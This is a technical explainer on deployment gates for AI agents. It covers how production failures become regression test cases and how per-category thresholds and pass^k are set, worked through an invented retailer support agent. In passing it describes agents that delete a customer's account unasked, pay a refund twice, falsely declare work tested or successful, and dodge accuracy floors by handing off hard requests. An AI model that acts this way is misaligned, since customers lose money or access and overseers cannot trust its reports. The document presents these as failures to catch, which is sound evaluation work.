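# Deployment gates that tighten as production failures are added to evaluation suites

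## What a deployment gate is and how production failures feed it

A deployment gate is a rule for deciding, from test results, whether a new version of a system can be released. Software teams have used such rules for decades, and teams that build on large language models now use them too. The rules matter most for agents, which are systems where a model calls tools, such as a database search or a payment function, and acts on the results over many steps.

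Developers often change an agent by rewording its instructions, adding a tool or swapping the underlying model for a newer one, and any of these changes can break unrelated behaviour. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) describes how teams without tests wait for complaints, reproduce the problem by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else broke. A team with a deployment gate runs the candidate (the version proposed for release) against a fixed collection of tests, and releases it only if the results meet conditions the team wrote down beforehand. Until a candidate passes, the baseline (the version already in production) stays in place.

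Some gates also gain tests over time. When a version passes every condition but then fails with a real customer, the team turns that failure into a new test and runs it on every later candidate.

### What a test consists of

A test case is one task with a defined input, a defined environment and criteria for passing. For an agent, the environment includes the orders, accounts and tools that exist when the test begins. A trial is one attempt at the case. Model outputs vary from run to run, so a team usually runs several trials of each case, starting each from a clean copy of the environment. The team also decides how many trials must succeed for the case to pass, such as two out of three. The strict rule requires all k trials to succeed, and pass^k is the share of cases that meet it.

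A grader, which can be code, a second model with a written rubric, or a person, decides whether a trial passed. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it rejects good answers in an unexpected form. A model can grade free text, but someone has to check its verdicts against human ones. Human judgment sets the standard, but it is slow and expensive. If a case has several graders, the team decides whether all of them must pass or whether a weighted total is enough.

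Anthropic distinguishes two things a grader can check. The transcript is the complete record of the trial, including every message and tool call. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end. An agent may tell a customer that her flight is booked when the reservations database holds no booking, and a grader that reads only the closing message will pass it. The outcome alone isn't always enough either, because an agent can refund the right sum to someone it never identified. In the guide's refund example, code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and also that the agent verified the customer's identity and paid out no more than 100. But Anthropic warns against grading a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. This suggests that a grader should require a step only where leaving it out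 is itself a failure.

The cases together form the evaluation suite, and a category is a group of cases within it that has its own pass threshold.

A deployment gate, which Anthropic doesn't define, is the rule a team adds to an evaluation suite to turn its results into a decision to release, hold for review or block. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) states such a rule formally. An agent moves from its present state to a new one, *s′*, on evidence *e* only if *gate(s′, e)* is true. In their system, an agent leaves the draft state when it scores at least 0.80 for faithfulness, at least 0.90 for both correctness and accurate tool use, and above 0.70 for helpfulness, answers within 15 seconds, and keeps its rate of harmful output under 5%. To reach production, it must keep meeting those conditions over several rounds of evaluation, and a person must approve it.

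The evaluation suite is distinct from the gate, which is the rule that decides whether the suite's results allow a release. The same results can lead to a release under one rule and a block under another, so a large suite doesn't by itself make a strict gate.

### Regression suites and capability suites

A regression is something the baseline did correctly but the candidate does not. A regression suite checks for these using tasks the agent already handles. Anthropic expects a pass rate of nearly 100%, so any drop is a sign that something broke. A capability suite holds tasks the agent still struggles with. Its pass rate should start low so that developers have something to improve.

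Mixing capability and regression cases in one suite makes the score hard to interpret. If the total falls by three points, the agent may have lost old skills or the team may have added hard new tasks. The two kinds of cases also need different release conditions, because an agent that passes 30% of a deliberately difficult capability suite would never ship if it were held to the regression standard. Descript, which makes a video editor with a built-in agent, runs separate suites for quality and regressions. Once an agent reliably passes a capability case, the case can "graduate", in Anthropic's word, to the regression suite, where it checks that the agent still has the skill.

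When a production failure is first added as a case, the version in production already fails it, so a candidate that also fails it hasn't, strictly speaking, regressed. Until a fix works, the case functions like a capability case with a deadline. It then joins the regression suite.

### One turn of the cycle

From here on, this report uses the invented example of a retailer whose customer support agent can look up orders, read the returns policy, pay refunds and delete customer accounts. The agent's evaluation suite has 160 cases, 40 in each of four categories: order status, return eligibility, refunds and account closure. If the agent gets an order's status wrong, it can correct itself in the next message. A mistaken refund is harder to recover, and nobody can fully restore a deleted account.

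The first version passes the gate and the retailer releases it. The team then observes it in production by logging transcripts and tool calls and reading complaints. In the second week, a customer asks about a late parcel, gets a good answer and writes, "Thanks, you can close this now." The agent deletes her account. None of the 40 account-closure cases includes a customer who says "close" to mean ending the conversation. This is an escape, a failure that reaches production even though the version passed the gate.

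Her complaint goes to the support queue, where somebody has to find the transcript and look for others like it. Anthropic recommends drawing evaluation tasks from the support queue and the bug tracker, starting with the failures that hurt users most. According to its guide, 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures are enough to begin with, because early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to see in a small sample.

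Next the team writes a case that sets up an account with a parcel in transit, reuses the customer's closing sentence, and includes a grader that checks whether the account still exists at the end. Before fixing the failure, the team runs the case against the version in production. If that version passes every trial, the case does not reproduce the failure.

The team then fixes the agent, perhaps by instructing it to ask for explicit confirmation before any deletion. Because the new instruction applies to every conversation, the team runs all 161 cases in the suite. The agent may now pester customers who have already confirmed twice, or ask for confirmation before refunds as well. If the results satisfy the gate, the retailer releases the new version and the team resumes monitoring.

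The drawback of this method is that somebody lost an account before the test case existed. Anthropic lists the same drawback for production monitoring in general, because problems reach users before the team knows about them. That may be acceptable when the team can repair the harm, but waiting for failures to supply the tests is a poor plan when it can't. This is the main argument for writing some rules in advance.

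AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in its guidance on agents that when teams create their test sets once and never refresh them, their agents keep passing the tests while real failures go unnoticed.

### Where the practice comes from

Programmers have long written a test for each bug they fix. *Testing Practices*, part of the manual for the PHP testing tool PHPUnit, recommends reproducing the defect, finding the smallest piece of code that shows it, and writing an automated test that fails now and will pass after the repair, all before repairing the defect. Keeping the test makes it less likely that a later change will undo the fix. Google's *Testing for Reliability* compares the resulting collection of tests to a "gallery of rogue bugs".

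Programmers noticed early that a growing regression suite becomes expensive to run. Simon Fraser University's course page *Regression Testing* quotes Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, which argues that in theory programmers must rerun all earlier tests after each fix, and that even approximating this is very costly. Microsoft's *The Minefield Myth (Part 2)* advises testers to choose regression cases carefully to avoid overloading the suite.

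The routine has to change for agents. Ordinary code mostly gives the same result for the same input, so one run of a test is enough. An agent can pass a case one day and fail it the next with nothing changed, so each case needs several trials. If the retailer runs each of its 161 cases five times, every candidate requires 805 simulated conversations. Fixes are also harder to contain, because a sentence added to an agent's instructions is present in every conversation, while a programmer can often confine a fix to a few lines of code. Brooks's full rerun is therefore more necessary for agents, and also more expensive.

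*The ML Test Score*, a 2017 paper by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, gives an early description of a deployment gate for machine learning. It lists 28 tests of whether a system is ready for production, one of which requires an automated system to "bless" or "veto" each newly trained model before it serves real traffic. The paper suggests loose thresholds on a validation set to catch a slow decline over many versions, and tighter thresholds against the previous version's predictions to catch a sudden drop. Other tests call for trying the new model on a small fraction of traffic first and for being able to return quickly to the old one. The list was partly an ambition even at Google, where no single test was in use at more than 80% of the several dozen teams surveyed.

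None of the 28 tests requires a team to turn production failures into test cases. The closest is a suggestion that human raters label a selection of logged inputs and that the team hold some of these back to check the model's predictions. These inputs reflect ordinary traffic and may not include any of the failures.

Feeding production results back into the test suite is central to evaluation-driven development and operations (EDDOps), which Kang and Wang credit to Xia and colleagues. Xia's group first published it in November 2024 and has revised it since. The process has four steps: plan the evaluation around goals and risks, develop test cases, evaluate the agent both before release and in live use, then analyse the results and improve the agent. Developers use results and logs from earlier rounds to write new cases. The group had reviewed 134 academic and 27 industry sources and found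 that 125 of the academic ones evaluated systems only before deployment. Only 39 of the academic sources reported using the results to improve the design, compared with 22 of the 27 industry sources. The group's own case study, an assistant for Australian tax professionals, provides little evidence that feeding live failures back into the test suite works, because their involvement ended largely before deployment and they did not test this step.

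### Four ways to tighten

A team can tighten a gate by adding cases, splitting categories more finely, raising thresholds, or adding zero-tolerance rules. These are separate decisions, and a team that only adds cases can easily believe the other changes have been made too.

Suppose the retailer requires 90% in each category, or 36 cases out of 40. After the wrongly deleted account is added as a case, account closure has 41 cases, and 37 must pass. A candidate that passes the 40 old cases but deletes the customer's account again scores 97.6%, so the retailer still releases it. Adding cases can even loosen a gate. If the team adds 20 easy refund cases, the floor for refunds becomes 54 out of 60. A candidate that passes all 20 but only 34 of the original 40 would have been blocked before at 85%, and now passes with exactly 54. A new case tightens the gate only if the rule gives it enough weight,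 for instance by placing it in a regression suite where nearly every case must pass.

Splitting a category can block a candidate even when no cases are added and no floor is raised. Suppose 8 of the 40 refund cases involve gift cards, and a candidate fails 4 of those and nothing else. It passes the refund category with 36 out of 40. If gift-card refunds become their own category, the candidate scores 4 out of 8 there and the gate blocks it. Breck and colleagues similarly warn that accuracy can rise by 1% overall while falling by 50% in one country.

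Kang and Wang describe a real but very small case. An agent built on Amazon's Nova Pro model scored 0.733 for helpfulness on single questions, just above the floor of 0.70. It scored only 0.22 on multi-turn conversations, which had to meet the same floor separately, so they kept it out of production. The test used 15 single questions and 9 conversations with mock data, so it provides little evidence about Nova Pro. In an initial run of five prompts, a Nova Pro agent is also marked as passing with a correctness score of 0.80, although the stated floor is 0.90. The paper is good evidence of how a finer category works, but weaker evidence that teams enforce their written thresholds.

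The most familiar change is to raise a threshold, for example from 36 refund cases out of 40 to 38. A threshold can also rise without anybody editing it if it is set relative to the last released model, because each better release raises the standard for the next. Breck and colleagues propose pairing an absolute limit (an error rate under 5% on a given slice of the data) with a relative one (a change of less than 1% from the last released model). If the retailer's baseline passes 39 refund cases and the gate allows a loss of at most one, the candidate must pass 38, even if the written threshold is only 36.

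All of these let a team offset one failure with many successes, which a zero-tolerance rule does not allow. Kang and Wang's gate sets an ordinary threshold for harmful output, under 5%, so an agent that produces 4 harmful answers in 100 meets it. The retailer could instead block the release if the agent makes a single deletion the customer did not ask for, in any trial of any case. That rule would have stopped the candidate with 97.6%. It also covers more than the case that prompted it, including the 40 order-status cases, where the agent should not delete anything.

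## Collecting production failures and turning them into test cases

None of these changes helps with a failure that nobody notices. The customer who lost her account complained. But suppose another customer returns a pair of headphones, and the agent's call to the refund tool times out, so the agent calls it again. Both refunds go through, and she receives 120 dollars instead of 60. She has little reason to report it, and the transcript ends with a polite message about a successful refund. Whether this failure becomes a test case depends on where the team looks for failures.

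### What each source misses

| Source | What it brings | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User reports (a thumbs-down, a feedback form) | The exact reply that displeased someone | Errors the user didn't notice or didn't bother to report |
| Support tickets | Failures that cost a customer money or access | Failures the customer can live with, or profits from |
| Monitoring alerts | Crashes, error codes, slow responses | Fluent wrong answers, and wrong actions that return no error |
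| Randomly sampled transcripts | An estimate of how common each failure is | Rare failures |
| Incident reviews | The full chain of causes behind one failure | Anything nobody declared an incident |
| Blocked releases | Failures caught before they reach a customer | Whatever the suite doesn't test |

User reports and support tickets capture only the failures that users notice, care enough to report and know how to report, so they over-represent failures that are severe and easy to see. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly deletes 10 accounts in a month and gives 200 customers the wrong return deadline. If 80% of the customers with deleted accounts complain, and 1% of those with a wrong deadline do, the team receives eight complaints about deletions and two about deadlines. Deletions then appear to be four times as common as deadline errors, although deadline errors are 20 times as common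 as deletions.

Anthropic likewise describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe issues, and adds that users rarely explain why something failed. In the 16 interviews behind *Feedback by Design* (2026), users commonly reacted to a bad answer by first rephrasing the request. Inexperienced users often gave up, and several didn't know they could give feedback at all. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) covers 40 products with generative features, 8 of which had no feedback mechanism.

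In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure the failures that user complaints miss. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it marked 62,557 as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were plainly visible, and the rest were mixed.

The 79% share of failures that were invisible is probably too high for a support agent. Most of the conversations contain only one user message, so there is no later message where the user could object, and the share drops to 50% in longer conversations. The labels also come from a model, Claude, though GPT-5.4 agreed with it on 94% of a sample of 10,000 conversations. When newer models answered 2,000 of the same single-message prompts, they failed less often, but most of their failures were still invisible.

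Monitoring alerts don't fill this gap, because they mostly respond to technical errors. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, reviewed 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent that went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In one, a logging bug saved an error page in place of news, and the model sent its user a confident report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis". People reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while the system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none. Wu chose incidents because they were silent, and all of them come from one system, so the 70% figure is weak evidence about failures in general.

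Agents don't reliably detect failures either. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents detected corrupted tool results 32 percentage points less often than faults that came with an error message. They missed the corruption in 41% of trials.

Reading random transcripts is the best way to find ordinary failures that nobody has noticed, but finding rare ones this way takes a lot of reading. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 5,000 and the team reads 200 a week, the chance of seeing it in a given week is about 4%. The team learns more about each failure from an incident review, but somebody has to notice the incident first. Blocked releases mostly reveal failures the team already knew how to test for. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 execution traces from seven agent frameworks. In these cases, the code could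 pass its tests and still break a security requirement.

The retailer's best chance of finding the double refund is to query for orders where refunds exceed the amount paid, a search that none of these sources provides by default. This only works for failures somebody has thought of, but it takes minutes and covers every order.

### Triage

After a week of collecting, the retailer might have 60 reports but far fewer distinct failures. The team first merges duplicates and counts the reports of each failure. It should merge by cause, because the same fault can look different in different conversations. Wu first sorted incidents by the job or file that had failed, but dropped that scheme because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs.

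Next the team ranks the failures by harm and frequency. The frequency should come from sampled transcripts or a log search, since ticket counts have the bias described above. For example, after someone reads one double-refund transcript, the team can search the logs for two refund calls for one order within a minute and count the cases. A simple ranking multiplies the number of occurrences by the average loss. This works for refunds but not for deleted accounts, which belong at the top after a single occurrence.

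Someone then identifies the cause, because a label such as "wrong refund" describes only the symptom, and two failures with the same symptom may need different repairs. Wu's reviews look for a trigger, an amplifier that let the fault spread, and a concealer that hid it. In the double refund, the trigger is the timeout, the amplifier is a refund tool that will pay the same refund twice, and the concealer is the agent's cheerful closing message combined with the lack of a check comparing refunds with payments. Each suggests a different repair, and rewording the agent's instructions addresses none of them directly.

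*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a published trace in which one agent runs a test script. A second agent thanks it for the results and declares the solution tested, although the trace shows no completed interactive test. A team that labels this failure "not enough testing" may ask for more tests, when the system needs a check that a test finished.

### Sending each failure to the right fix

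*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to decide who should act on a failure. The method starts from a written requirement, which Song calls a behavior contract, that states what the agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must decline for lack of evidence. A separate library describes the scenarios that test each rule. The team compares production runs with both the contract and the library.

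If the contract and a scenario both cover the situation, the failure is an execution fault. For example, the retailer's contract might state a 30-day return window and a scenario might test it, but the agent quotes 14 days from an outdated policy page. The people who maintain the code or the knowledge source fix such faults.

If the contract has a rule but no scenario tests it, the suite has a gap. The double refund is an example. The contract forbids refunding more than the customer paid, but no scenario includes a timeout, so the team adds one that does.

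A defect in the contract itself goes to the person who owns the requirement. For example, "Delete the account when the customer asks to close it" doesn't settle what the agent should do when a customer writes "you can close this now". If a developer writes a test before the owner decides, the test turns the developer's guess into policy. Song also lets a team leave a failure unassessed when there is too little evidence to classify it.

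The scheme is useful mainly because it stops a team from responding to every failure by adding a sentence to the prompt. Its one weakness is that filing the double refund as a missing scenario adds a test but doesn't stop the agent from paying twice, so somebody also has to repair the system. Song doesn't measure whether routing failures this way improves anything. The paper's two case studies are a small program with no language model and a moderation example with invented numbers.

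### How much of this software can do

Researchers have tried to automate triage, with mixed results. *ProbeLLM* (2026) converts each failure into a vector, so that similar failures lie close together, and clusters the vectors to find dense groups. It then compares failures at the edge of a group with the nearest inputs the model handled correctly, to find where the weakness stops. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) applies a similar routine to production logs. It groups the failures, labels each group as fixable or external, and probes the live model to confirm that the weakness is systematic.

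Finding the cause inside a long transcript is harder. Researchers call this failure attribution, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as predicting the earliest step whose error ultimately made the run fail. Step accuracy is the share of runs where the predicted step is correct. Agent accuracy is a more lenient measure for systems with several agents, and is the share of runs where the predicted step belongs to the right agent.

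On Who&When, a public benchmark for this task, the method in *FALAT* (2026) finds the right step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated transcripts and 29.1% of the harder hand-crafted ones. The best combination in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies the right agent in 72.3% of cases but the right step in 50.0%. The method in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) identifies the right type of failure 42% to 46% of the time, compared with 18% to 21% for a model given only the transcript. It finds the exact step 28% to 31% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% for that model.

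These numbers come from different datasets, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The human labels are also uncertain. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that identifying the decisive step can take expert knowledge and that the annotations are often ambiguous. All of this work also starts with runs already known to have failed, and finding those runs is a large part of the problem in production.

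Software that misidentifies the step that failed half the time can still save a reader from going through the log from the beginning. But it shouldn't write test cases unsupervised, because a test aimed at the wrong step can pass while the real failure continues.

### From transcript to test case

Once the team has chosen a failure and named its cause, it turns the transcript into something it can run repeatedly.

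Turning a failure into a test case starts with removing personal data. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a tool that redacts recordings before storing them and preserves the structure the tests rely on. If the retailer replaces an order number with a made-up one, the new number has to be the same in the customer's message, the lookup result and the refund call, or the agent will fail for a reason unrelated to the original failure. The team should leave the rest of the data unchanged. Song asks that test data keep the missing fields, conflicting records and error states found in production, since these may have caused the failure.

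Then the team freezes the environment. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) lists what to hold fixed, including the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the stopping rule and the starting state of the data, and warns that a random seed doesn't guarantee the same output from a remote model. Tool responses need particular care. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, reports a test in which the replay supplied stored responses for the model but not for the tools, and the replayed program tried to open a real network connection to the recorded host. A refund case with the same flaw could pay out real money.

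The next step is to write the pass criterion, which for the double refund can be one sentence: when the trial ends and no request is pending, the ledger shows exactly one refund, of 60 dollars, for this order. Everything the grader will check must be clear from the agent's task and instructions. Anthropic mentions a task in Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, even though the tests checked only one location. An agent could fail that task without making a mistake.

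Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible and a model where necessary. Code suits the refund case because the ledger shows whether the refund was made. A model that reads transcripts can do badly here. On one set of tasks in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), the best model judge scored 0.54 at spotting false claims of success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The grader should read the full ledger, not just the final balance. Otherwise, an agent that pays twice and then reverses one payment would pass, even though the customer saw money arrive and disappear. The grader should ignore fields that change on every run, such as timestamps and tracking identifiers.

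A reference solution is a known working answer that passes every grader. It shows that the case is solvable and that the graders accept a correct result. Anthropic's guide reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because a grader expecting "96.124991…" rejected "96.12". After researchers fixed such errors and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. If an agent fails a case in every one of many trials, the case is the first thing to check for errors.

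The team then asks two people who know the refund rules to judge some transcripts separately. Anthropic's standard is that both should reach the same verdict. If they keep disagreeing, Song would have the team revisit the contract, because the rule is probably unclear.

Finally, as with the deleted account, the team checks that the old version fails the case and the fixed one passes. Five trials may not be enough. If the old version pays twice in 20% of attempts, all five trials will pass about a third of the time, and the team will wrongly discard the case.

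Skipping this check is risky when a model writes the tests. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), researchers planted faults in real code changes, had models write regression tests for the faulty code, and accepted the tests without review. The tests enforced between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults, so correcting those faults later would have made the tests fail.

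Chawla and Koul add a third version to the check, with a harmless edit that should also pass. They built six incidents, including a refund whose amount came from the order number. Their tests replay the recorded model output but run the tool's code live, and they correctly passed or failed all three versions of every incident. A comparison test that also replayed the tool's recorded output marked all three versions as failing in every incident, because the repaired code never ran. The incidents are small and use simulated models, so the results show that the method works in principle but reveal little about how many real faults it would catch.

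### Why replay needs more than a recording

The simplest way to freeze a tool is to record its responses and replay them in the same order. This fails when the agent makes its calls in a different order. In Song's example, the recorded agent fetches a customer's product review and then the moderation policy. A new version fetches the policy first, which is just as good, but the replay returns the review, so the new version fails a test it should have passed.

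Song's remedy is to replace the real tool with a test double, which chooses its response by the arguments of the call. A request for the policy then returns the policy, whenever the agent makes it. Chawla and Koul's tool gives the third call to a particular tool that tool's third recorded response. This still works if the agent calls two different tools in the reverse order. But if the agent looks up order B before order A, it gets A's record under B's name, and Chawla and Koul's tool raises no error because the number of lookups hasn't changed.

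When the agent changes something, the test double has to keep a simulated ledger and update it, as well as match on arguments. The retailer's agent, for example, may look up the same order before and after paying a refund, and the two lookups should return different results even though their arguments are identical.

The team also needs a rule for calls the recording doesn't contain. A later version of the recorder, also described under the title *NovaFabric* (2026), stops the replay by default if a call has no match or a recorded response goes unused. This is safe for debugging, but a gate that counted every stopped replay as a failure would penalize an agent for finding a shorter route. It makes more sense to mark such a trial as invalid and have someone extend the test double. Song warns that a simulator can share blind spots with the grader, and so wants a small live release to confirm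 any improvement seen in simulation.

### Variants and opposite cases

A test built from one recorded incident checks only one input. Chawla and Koul measured how little that covers by making 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Their tests detected 51 of the changes. No test built from the same recordings could have detected 110 of the other 141, because the recorded input either never reached the changed code or led to the same decision anyway. None of the undetected changes allowed the original unsafe action, so the tests did guard against an exact repeat.

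Production failures seldom repeat exactly. When Wu audited 15 incidents, the system's automated checks had prevented none of them, but afterwards blocked the same failures 87% of the time. So a team should write variants of each failure that keep the cause and change the details. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents*, likewise propose adding synthetic cases to the real ones. *ProbeAgent* (2026) automates part of this by turning an explanation of a failure into new executable tests, which also show whether the explanation was right.

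Variants of a failure all call for the same change in the agent's behavior, and the agent can overcorrect. Anthropic faced this problem when it built tests for web search in Claude. If the tests had only covered questions that need a search, such as the weather, a model that searched for everything would have passed. The team therefore included questions that Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. It revised both the prompts and the tests many times to balance searching too often against searching too rarely.

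An opposite case puts the agent in a similar situation where the behaviour that caused the failure is correct. The best ones differ from the original as little as possible, because the agent can easily tell the two cases apart if the difference is large.

### The double refund as five cases

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) simulated a set of services to study what agents do when a request fails but may still have taken effect. The simulated faults are easy to adapt to the retailer. In all five cases below, the customer has returned 60-dollar headphones and asks for her money back. A case passes if the ledger shows exactly one 60-dollar refund once nothing is pending.

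| Case | What the agent sees | What has happened | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Timeout | The refund went through, and the order record shows it | Check the record and stop |
| Variant 1 | Server error | The refund went through, and the order record shows it | Check the record and stop |
| Variant 2 | Timeout | The refund went through, but the record takes two minutes to show it | Wait for the record to update, then stop |
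| Variant 3 | Timeout | The refund is still in progress and goes through ten minutes later | Avoid a second payment |
| Opposite | Timeout | The refund never went through | Try again |

The variants differ in difficulty. In Li's tests, six leading models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs in the situation of the original case, 8% after a misleading server error, and 56% when the first request was still in progress. Among agents that checked before retrying, 13.4% duplicated the action when the record lagged, against 0.8% when it was up to date. Li's simulated refund tool, unlike the retailer's, ignores repeated requests, so the duplicates were things like posts, tickets and emails.

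Without the opposite case, the team could pass the other four by telling the agent never to retry a refund, and customers whose refunds had really failed would get nothing. *RetryBench* (2026) similarly points out that a score that counts only duplicates rewards a model that always leaves the problem unresolved.

The reference solution is now a problem because the agent sees the same thing in variant 3 and the opposite case, a timeout and then an order record with no refund, until the delayed payment lands. Li proves that an agent relying on checks alone can't handle both. An agent that always completes the refund in the opposite case will pay twice in variant 3 whenever the payment is delayed longer than the agent waits. Waiting helps only if the retailer knows the longest possible delay. The team has learned, before spending a week on the prompt, that no wording of the agent's instructions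 will pass all five cases.

The fix belongs in the refund tool. An idempotency key is a label sent with a request so that the payment service carries out the request only once, however often it arrives. When Li let every action accept such a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried, so the retailer should have ordinary code attach the key instead of the agent. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the action, its details and a time window. If the code recomputes that key after the window has passed, the retry gets a new key and the customer gets a second refund. A key based on the return's record number avoids this.

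The team first runs the old version, which retries blindly, so it fails the original case and all three variants but passes the opposite case. With the key added, the same agent passes all five. The suite now has 166 cases, 45 of them about refunds.

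## Setting an accuracy threshold for each category

Suppose the retailer's next candidate combines the repaired refund tool with shorter instructions. The team runs the baseline and the candidate on the same 166 cases, and the gate requires 95% accuracy across the whole suite.

| Category | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Order status | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Return eligibility | 36 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
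| Refunds | 39 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Account closure | 40 of 41 | 37 of 41 |
| Whole suite | 153 of 166 (92.2%) | 162 of 166 (97.6%) |

The candidate passes easily, although it fails four account-closure cases and the baseline fails only one. It could fail eight of the 41 closure cases and still reach 95% overall by passing every other case.

In Song's invented moderation example, a prompt edit raises the overall pass rate from 91.0% to 93.5%, but the agent now approves three product reviews that contain personal data. (The category counts in the example actually add up to 95.5%, so the average is even more misleading than Song intended.)

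A separate threshold for each category prevents this. With a 95% threshold, account closure needs 39 passes out of 41, so the gate would block this candidate.

### Choosing the floor

A floor should depend on what a mistake costs and on who would handle the request if the agent didn't. Suppose a support worker costs the retailer $4 per refund request and gets 2% of them wrong. The agent costs $0.40 per request, and a wrong refund costs $60 on average. Including mistakes, the worker costs $5.20 per request. The agent is cheaper if its mistakes cost less than $4.80 per request, which means an error rate under 8%. The break-even floor for refunds is therefore 92%.

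The same calculation gives very different floors for other categories. If a wrongly closed account costs 2,000 dollars and workers make that mistake once in 1,000 closures, the agent has to be right about 99.7% of the time. Forty-one cases can't confirm that rate, which is one reason teams write absolute rules for irreversible actions. If a wrong order status costs only 5 dollars, the agent would break even with 74% of its answers wrong. No retailer would accept that, so a better guide here is the baseline's record of passing 38 of 40 cases, a level of service customers are used to.

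These break-even rates apply to ordinary traffic, but the team built part of the suite from failures, so its cases are probably harder than the average conversation. The baseline might pass 87% of the refund cases and still handle 97% of real refund requests correctly. To apply the 92% figure, the team needs a random sample of production conversations. For the collected failures, the baseline's score on the same cases is a more useful reference.

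An agent that can hand requests to a person may meet an accuracy threshold by handing over every difficult one. Song therefore counts needless refusals and referrals as a separate outcome and sets a limit on them that accounts for how many requests the human reviewers can handle.

Grading errors also limit how high a floor can be. If a model grader wrongly rejects 3% of good answers, a perfect agent scores 97% and can't reliably meet a floor of 98%. When a grader returns no verdict, Song counts the trial as a failure under a safety rule, but leaves it out of the total under a quality rule and reports it separately. With 36 passes, 2 failures and 2 trials without a verdict, the pass rate is 90% under the safety rule and 94.7% under the quality rule.

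### A fixed floor or the baseline's score

A fixed floor doesn't account for how well the current version performs. If the floor for account closure were 90%, the candidate would pass with 37 of 41, and customers would lose something that works today. Requiring the candidate to do at least as well as the current version would catch this.

But a strict version of that rule blocks many good candidates. Suppose the old and new versions each have a 95% chance of passing any case, and the team runs both on 40 cases. If the results are independent, the new version will score lower than the old one about 39% of the time by chance, so the team has to allow some margin, such as one lost case. With only a relative rule, though, the agent can lose a case at every release and may have lost five after five releases. Pairing the relative rule with a fixed floor, as Breck and colleagues propose, limits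 the total decline.

The team also has to decide whether to rerun the baseline each time. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a framework that regression-tests agents and can reuse stored baseline runs, which halves the number of new runs. Song requires the team to rerun both versions whenever it revises the cases. Reusing stored results is reasonable only while the cases, tools and underlying model stay the same, and a provider may change the model without notice.

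### Passing once and passing every time

All these scores are based on one trial per case. With several trials, the team can use pass^k, which requires every trial to succeed, or pass@k, which Anthropic defines as the likelihood of at least one success in k trials. If an agent passes 75% of the time and its trials are independent, pass^3 is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, while pass@3 is about 98%.

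Pass@k suits a tool whose user can discard the failures, such as a coding assistant that writes five patches and keeps one that works. A customer asking for a refund has a single conversation, so pass^k is more relevant to the retailer.

The 42% figure assumes that every case has the same 75% pass rate. An agent that always passes three quarters of its cases and always fails the rest also averages 75%, but its pass^3 is 75% instead of 42%. Comparing pass^3 with the ordinary pass rate therefore shows whether failures are scattered across cases or concentrated in particular ones. Concentrated failures are usually easier to investigate because the team can reproduce them.

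A threshold also becomes much stricter when it applies to pass^k, which counts a case as passed only if all k trials succeed. Song suggests running three to five trials and gives 95% as an example of a quality threshold. If every case is equally hard, reaching 95% on pass^5 requires a success rate of about 99% on each trial.

The cost of extra trials varies widely. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs 5 to 15 dollars, so testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost 25,000 to 75,000 dollars. Bhardwaj's experiments used much simpler tasks and cost 227 dollars for 7,605 trials, or about 3 cents each.

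Running each case several times is useful when a single failure does serious harm, or when the agent sometimes passes a case and sometimes fails it. It is less useful for estimating how well the agent handles a whole category. Suppose the agent always passes 80% of refund situations and passes the other 20% half the time, for an average of 90%. If the test is limited to 200 conversations, running 40 cases five times each gives an estimate that is typically off by about 3.5 percentage points. Running 200 different cases once each covers more situations, so the estimate is typically off by 2.1 points. Repeated trials also have to be separate attempts, and Bhardwaj warns that some providers store responses and return them again for identical inputs.

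### How often chance decides

Even a well-chosen floor will produce wrong decisions if the category is small. With 40 cases, a 95% floor requires at least 38 passes. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% meets the floor, but the gate will still block it in about 32% of runs. The gate will also let through an agent with a true pass rate of 90% in about 22% of runs.

If the cutoff drops to 37 passes, one error becomes less common and the other more common. The gate then wrongly blocks the 95% agent only 14% of the time, but it wrongly passes the 90% agent 42% of the time. Reducing both errors takes more cases. With 400 cases and a cutoff of 372, the rates are about 3% and 2%, respectively.

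The number of categories matters too. The table below assumes ten independent categories of 40 cases each, all requiring 38 passes.

| True pass rate in every category | Chance of clearing one category | Chance of clearing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | Almost none |
| 95% | 68% | 2% |
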